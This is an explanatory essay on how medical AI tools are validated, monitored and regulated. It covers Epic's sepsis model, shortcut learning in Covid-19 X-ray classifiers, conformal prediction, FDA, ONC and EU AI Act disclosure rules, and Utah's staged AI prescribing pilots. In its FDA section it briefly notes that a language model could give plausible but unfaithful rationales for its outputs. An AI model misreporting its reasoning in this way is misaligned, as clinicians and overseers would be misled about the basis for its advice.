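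In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

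Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version during 227,091 visits to four American health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the systems fairly, they used whatever cut-off caught 60% of sepsis cases at each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
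| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. These figures were fair this time, although results varied more across the four systems. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same places. The new version was more complicated and did better at all of them, which supports those who put performance before readability. But its definition, inputs and local training also differed, so the comparison does not show that the added complexity was responsible for the improvement.

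An alert was less likely to be correct in Michigan than at MetroHealth in Ohio, even though sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan, because the model raised far more false alarms there. Wong and colleagues suggest that large referral hospitals have more complicated patients, and that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay. With Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

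Differences in hospital routine also affected the results. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. Including them lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

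Clinicians may also behave differently once a tool is in use, which makes its accuracy harder to measure. In this study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order both cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a borderline patient, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. A useful alert can also count as a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, because the patient then never meets the definition.

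In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The 2026 study did not examine whether the second version saved lives.

### How researchers found the Covid-19 shortcuts

Hospitals were using Epic's first model before outsiders found its weaknesses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined outside testing with explanations to expose the shortcuts in Covid-19 X-ray models.

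One study trained neural networks to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays, using the same approach as several published studies. The 408 X-rays of patients with Covid-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while more than 112,000 X-rays without it came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two collections therefore also predicted the diagnosis. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first set.

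The outside test revealed a serious failure but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some of the less worrying explanations. Simpler models lost as much performance, so the networks' complexity did not explain the drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 on it.

Heat maps then suggested what the networks might be using. They often highlighted the letters that mark a film's left or right side, arrows someone had added, and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. This network made the lungs hazier, as the disease does, but it also added or removed the letters and changed the borders.

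DeGrave and colleagues checked these suggestions by editing films. When they gave a negative film the side marker from a positive one, the predicted odds of Covid-19 rose. Swapping markers changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the film also raised the odds, although a patient's posture has nothing to do with the infection.

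They also found that outside testing can miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative films in both sets, so a network that relied on position could do well on both. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in either set. If men were more likely to test positive everywhere, a network could gain accuracy at every hospital by recognising men. Some of the performance that the networks kept in Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

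Each method revealed something the other could not. Testing on the Spanish films showed how much performance the networks would lose, which a heat map could not show. Some maps highlighted the lungs and would have reassured anyone who saw only those. The explanations led researchers to particular shortcuts, including one that would have gone undetected in the outside test, but researchers needed the edited films to confirm that the networks used these shortcuts.

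DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results are good evidence for requiring this kind of audit, but weaker evidence for showing radiologists a heat map with each film. They also recommend collecting and processing training films the same way as the films the tool will read, which would keep many shortcuts out of the training data.

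### Auditing skin classifiers with dermatologists

It can take a specialist to tell whether a feature in a photograph of a mole matters to the diagnosis, whereas a side marker on an X-ray is obviously irrelevant. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore had dermatologists help audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered each photograph so that a classifier would rate it as more or less likely to show melanoma, and the dermatologists described in medical terms what had changed.

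The classifiers used the pattern of pigment in the mole, as dermatologists do. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so a clinic with different equipment might get different results. It is less clear whether relying on skin texture is a mistake, because texture could reflect sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma. The audit identifies features worth testing, and running the classifiers on photographs from other clinics would show how many errors those features cause.

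### From the average to one patient

An overall figure can be misleading even at the hospital that produced it. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and few of them had sepsis. A model can fairly easily give a lower score to someone with a sprained ankle than to someone who is gravely ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

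Results for subgroups help, but some subgroups are small. At the smallest hospitals in the study, only 102 visits involved sepsis. A patient also belongs to many subgroups. If the radiologist's patient is a 70-year-old woman with kidney disease and a recent chest operation, a study may have included hundreds of people with each of these characteristics but nobody with all of them.

Calibration has limits too. Dutta and colleagues warn that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. Even a perfectly calibrated score reflects the average risk of everyone who receives it. If half of the patients scoring 0.82 belong to a group in which 95% have pneumonia, and the other half to a group in which 69%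 do, the tool is well calibrated overall, but its score is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

### A method for showing uncertainty

Software can also flag cases for the radiologist when it cannot narrow the answer to one diagnosis. Conformal prediction does this by replacing the single diagnosis with a set of possible ones, built to include the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

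Suppose the software divides a total score of 1 among pneumonia, collapsed lung and neither. The hospital takes 99 films with confirmed diagnoses that nobody used to train the software. For each film, it subtracts the score of the correct diagnosis from 1, so a film on which the software gave the correct diagnosis 0.75 gets 0.25. A large number means that the software did badly. The hospital then sorts the 99 numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which in this example is 0.70. For every new film, the software lists each diagnosis that would get 0.70 or less, meaning each one with a score of at least 0.30:

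| Film | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung | Neither | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.06 | Pneumonia |
| B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | Pneumonia, collapsed lung |
| C | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | All three |

Film A gets a single answer, while film C gets a clear sign that the software doesn't know. The guarantee, as *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives it, is

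P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the correct diagnosis, C is the set and α is the error rate the hospital chose, here 10%. The reason is simple. If the new film is the same kind of film as the other 99, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set includes the correct diagnosis. This holds however bad the software is, although poor software will produce long lists.

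The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. *Beyond Heuristics*, a chemistry paper, warns that a model can cover one group too well and another too poorly while its overall figure looks right. For example, the sets could include the correct diagnosis for 94% of 900 ordinary patients but only 54% of 100 who have had a chest operation, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The software also isn't necessarily right 90% of the time when it lists only pneumonia. A hospital can calibrate separately for each group if it has enough confirmed cases in each.

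The guarantee also depends on new patients being like the earlier ones. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four versions of the method on a model that sorts pancreatic cancers into two types. The target was 95% coverage, but the best version reached only 85.3% on a different group of patients, and correcting for the differences between groups did not close the gap. That version named exactly one type for every patient, so it was wrong for about one patient in seven without marking any case as uncertain.

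This is a serious weakness for a radiologist with an unusual patient. The sets come from the software's own scores, so if software trained on adults gives a child's film 0.82 for pneumonia, it will list pneumonia alone. Long lists can be a problem too. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with the labels that several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably included the correct class but often added unlikely ones.

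### Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

Hospitals can deal with many of these problems by testing a tool on their own patients. A silent run, as at Mass General Brigham, lets a hospital choose its own cut-off before any alerts reach staff.

ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, has published survey results on how many hospitals do this. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic records. Among those hospitals:

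| | At least some models | Most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% |

These figures are probably too favourable. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited replied, and one cannot tell from a "yes" how thorough the test was. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The figures also cover models for billing and scheduling. MedTech Dive reports that an earlier study of the 2023 survey found that 61% tested for accuracy, while ONC gives 80% for that year. The lower figure is close to the 63% that ONC reports for hospitals testing most or all of their models, so the two studies probably counted differently.

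*CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a smaller survey of 27 health systems, in which 92% tested AI before using it but only 44% had a dedicated data platform for testing. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing to ONC. They may need local testing most, because their patients and equipment probably differ from those of the large centres where researchers run most studies. But they also have the fewest cases to test with, so sharing data with similar hospitals may be their only way to get reliable figures.

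After installing a tool, a hospital can quickly check whether the share of patients flagged has changed, because that requires no confirmed diagnoses. It can also compare this month's data with the original validation data using a statistical test such as maximum mean discrepancy, which *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* describes. These checks can reveal a new scanner or a change in the patients, but not whether accuracy has fallen. To find that out, staff have to follow up patients, including some whom the tool cleared. Dutta and colleagues calculated the Epic model's performance for each week of their study and found no decline, but the study lasted less than six months.

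In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the nonprofit ECRI, said it had a contract from the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he gave no timetable. He also said that there "can't be any black boxes", but he wanted makers to provide something like a nutrition label, including who was represented in the data behind a device. Such a label would describe a tool's track record and limits rather than give reasons for each output. He advised hospitals to decide before introducing a tool how they will detect its failures and who has the authority to take it out of use.

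## What regulators require makers to disclose

A hospital that wants to test a tool on its own patients first needs to know what the maker tested, on whom and with what results. Regulators can require companies to disclose this, and they can also require reasons for individual outputs. In December 2026 the main American and European rules ask for evidence of performance much more consistently than for reasons:

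| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Reasons for an output | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | In force | In part | Yes |
| US review of medical devices | In force | No general duty | Yes |
| American, Canadian and British transparency principles | Voluntary | When available | Yes |
| US rule on predictive tools in record systems | In force until the end of December | No | Yes |
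| EU device regulation | In force | No general duty | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From August 2028 for medical devices | Where applicable | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Does not cover most diagnostic devices | Yes | No |

### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

American law treats diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four conditions, which Congress added in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The current guidance on them is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which dates from 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the conditions are. In plain terms, exempt software

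1. does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor;
2. works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines;
3. gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgment; and
4. lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The radiologist's software fails the first condition because it analyses an X-ray, so it is a device however good its explanations are. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information. If software uses her written findings to propose a diagnosis for her to review, and meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to regulate it. The distinction depends on the type of input, not on how easily she could check the advice, since she can look at an X-ray at least as easily as she can reread a report.

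Software that makes urgent recommendations also cannot be exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. The Epic sepsis model seems to fit that description. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot.

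Tools that work from text can more easily avoid being classed as devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance drew criticism. The revised version is more permissive about software that gives a single answer. A program may now suggest one diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results if the alternatives are highly improbable and a clinician reviews the suggestion. A language model could qualify if it met the fourth condition, but it would be a device if it gave the same answer to a patient instead of a doctor.

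For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling the clinician several things:

| Information | What it helps her understand |
|---|---|
| The tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Its limits |
| The inputs it needs and how good they must be | Its limits |
| The general method, such as machine learning or an expert panel | How it works |
| The data behind it and the results of validation | Its track record |
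| How it applied its logic to this patient, and any missing data | The reasons for this output |

The FDA illustrates the condition with an imaginary program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The label describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the maker summarises its performance. The program still does not meet the condition, because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it uses or which variables most influenced the recommendation. She also has no details of how the maker kept the development and validation data separate, or of the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity in those data, so she cannot judge whether the results apply to her patients.

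Only the last of these gaps concerns the reasons for an output. A list of SHAP values might fill it, although a doctor could misread them. The guidance includes no test of whether the reasons are faithful to the model, so a language model's plausible but unfaithful rationale might satisfy the guidance.

The exemption creates an odd incentive, because the FDA does not review the quality of the advice if the maker gives clinicians enough information to check it. Clinicians then have to rely on the maker's description of how the advice was validated. This makes sense only if people who can review the basis for a recommendation actually judge it independently. The doctors in the CORA study did not always do so, even though they had to assess every citation.

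The FDA recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and warns that this bias increases when a decision is urgent. The agency also suggests that some developers may need to test usability. Such a test could include wrong advice and measure how often clinicians reject it, which would show whether the fourth condition works as Congress intended.

### What clinicians can learn about an authorised device

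Software that fails any of the four conditions generally has to meet the FDA's rules for medical devices. The agency reviews evidence that the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on the market, but few makers have run a randomised trial. No general rule requires a device to give reasons for each output.

IDx-DR is an early example of a product authorised on performance alone. The software, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. It recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. The FDA's public announcement reported a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of the rest. The announcement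 also listed patients who should not have the test, such as those who have had laser treatment on the eye.

A family doctor can learn from this what the result means, which patients the software suits, and that researchers tested it in clinics something like hers. If she knows how common the disease is among her patients, she can also work out how likely a positive result is to be right. It would be right about 68% of the time if 20% of them had more than mild retinopathy, but only about 30% if 5% did. She cannot learn from the two accuracy figures what in a photograph led to a positive result, whether the software works equally well for every group of patients, or how a later version performs.

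*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 691 devices, found that almost half of the devices' public summaries did not give the study design and more than half did not give the size of the training data. About 95% had no information on patients' demographics, and only about a quarter reported sensitivity. Some makers may have published these details elsewhere or given them to the FDA in confidence, but a radiologist usually can't tell from the summary whether a study included patients like hers.

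Regulators have described what a better document would contain. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued voluntary transparency principles that cover labelling, user interface design and public disclosures, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance*. Under the principles, makers should disclose a device's logic "when available", whereas its performance and intended use carry no such condition. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft guidance marked "not for implementation", includes an example of a model card (a short standard description of a model) and an example of a public summary that contains one.

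The FDA is still asking what the rules should be for devices built on generative AI, such as language models. Its August 2026 discussion paper (FDA, 2026) covers how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, so a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor would rank below one that orders treatment by itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach.

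### The end of the federal model card

Another American rule came closer to requiring a full track record. ONC (2024), which runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic record software, revised its requirements for decision support. Makers have a strong reason to comply because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, makers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the list: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer validated it and will maintain it.

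None of the facts on this list explains an individual output. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule also covers only tools supplied as part of certified software. It applies to a sepsis score that comes with the record system, but not to X-ray software that a hospital buys separately.

The model card requirement is about to end. In October 2026 ONC finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, as *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports. ONC had proposed removing 34, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removes the model card requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B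 in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The requirement formally remains until the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October. A few provisions follow on 1 January.

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It is unclear whether anyone benefits from a disclosure. Few doctors will read 31 facts about a sepsis alert while a patient is waiting, and the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it.

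The people most likely to use a model card are the hospital staff who choose a tool and set its cut-off, so judging the card by its effect at the bedside overlooks its most likely use. For example, a hospital that knew how Epic had defined sepsis when testing its first model could have suspected, before switching it on, that the model might not warn doctors early.

Once the rule takes effect, some makers will still have a reason to describe their validation, because they must meet the FDA's fourth condition to stay exempt from device rules. Hospitals can also demand the information before they sign a contract. Large hospitals will probably find that easier than small and rural ones.

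### European duties, now and from 2028

The European Union's medical device regulation already requires makers to have enough clinical evidence, of good enough quality, to show that a device is safe and achieves its intended benefit. They must also keep collecting data after the device goes on sale. For all but the lowest-risk software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence, which does not have to come from a randomised trial. Prof. Valmed, the language model system, received its CE mark before the ALLIANCE trial found no improvement in doctors' diagnoses.

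Clinicians may not be able to see this evidence. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, and most diagnostic software is in a lower class. For most tools, a European radiologist has to rely on the instructions for use and whatever the maker or independent researchers have published.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will add duties on transparency and human oversight. A medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if it needs a notified body and either uses AI as a safety component or is itself an AI system. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already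 have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the transparency and human oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

Article 13 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that it is "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain an output.

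Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

From August 2028, both laws would apply to the pneumonia software. The device regulation would require its maker to have clinical evidence that it works, and the AI Act would require the maker to tell the hospital how to interpret the software's score and when to distrust it. The same notified body can check compliance with both.

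In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act may therefore never apply in their present form to diagnostic tools.

### Two readings of "sufficiently transparent"

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to enable users to interpret the systems' output, but it doesn't name a method. Depending on what "interpret" means, a maker could argue that a heat map, an interpretable model or a table of error rates is enough.

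On one reading, a radiologist can interpret "pneumonia, 0.82" only if she knows why the software produced it. The article's mention of features that explain an output supports this reading. So does Article 14, which gives the available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what helps people interpret outputs correctly. Someone who reads the law this way would expect at least a post hoc explanation with each film, and might consider a score without one unlawful.

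On the other reading, interpreting the output means knowing what it signifies. The radiologist needs to know whether 0.82 is a probability, how often patients with that score have pneumonia, and whether the maker tested the software on patients like hers. Most of the information Article 13 lists is of this kind. The words "where applicable" also suggest that the lawmakers expected some systems to have no explanatory features.

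The second reading fits the text better as a minimum, because a maker who supplied only a heat map would omit most of what the article lists. Good performance data alone would omit something the article requires only under certain conditions. But this minimum may not be enough for a tool that ranks treatments for a doctor and patient to discuss, since they might need reasons for the ranking to use it appropriately.

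Adding a heat map could make it harder to comply with Article 14. Clinicians might mistake the coloured patch for an outline of the disease and so misinterpret the output. The map might also lead them to accept more wrong advice, which would increase automation bias. A maker could address these concerns with an experiment that measured adoption and resistance with and without the map. Article 14 does not explicitly require such an experiment, but forthcoming technical standards could.

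Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could probably do that without describing how the model reached its output, for example by telling the patient that the software flagged the film and the doctor then looked again and agreed.

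The right covers only systems on a separate list in the Act's third annex. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not diagnostic devices in general. If diagnostic software misread a patient's chest X-ray, the patient would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86, though other laws might entitle them to information about their care.

### Permission in stages

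In Utah, the state is letting two companies' AI systems prescribe under supervision that loosens as they handle more patients. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

| Patients | What physicians do |
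|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake. An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, is being phased in more slowly. Physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. During the first stage, Doctronic must also send the state monthly figures on how many renewals the AI accepted and refused and on what the physicians decided, Healthesystems reports.

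This applies the validation approach in small steps. The company gains more independence by building a record of decisions that physicians have checked, without having to show how the AI reached them. But the number of patients doesn't measure how well the AI performs. Permission would depend on performance only if the state also set a maximum error rate and returned the AI to closer supervision when it exceeded that rate.

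The numbers of patients are also small. An AI that makes a mistake with 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect first stage would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, the error rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a mild acne cream, but a rare and serious mistake, such as treating a skin cancer as acne, could easily fail to appear among 500 people. Nolla Health reports treating more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months, a much larger number, but that figure does not measure how often mistakes occurred.

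Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians during the first five months, but this is limited evidence. The pilot was still in its first stage, so the results cover at most 250 patients, and the physicians who judged the AI worked for Doctronic. Physicians who see the AI's decision before making their own may also agree with it too readily, which would make its record look better than it should. The state's Office of AI Policy has started an independent review.

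A similar scheme for chest X-ray software would need more than physicians' agreement. A doctor can judge fairly quickly whether a cream is a reasonable choice for a patient's acne, but a radiologist who agrees with the software's diagnosis of pneumonia may be making the same mistake. The hospital would have to follow up the patients before deciding whether to relax its supervision.
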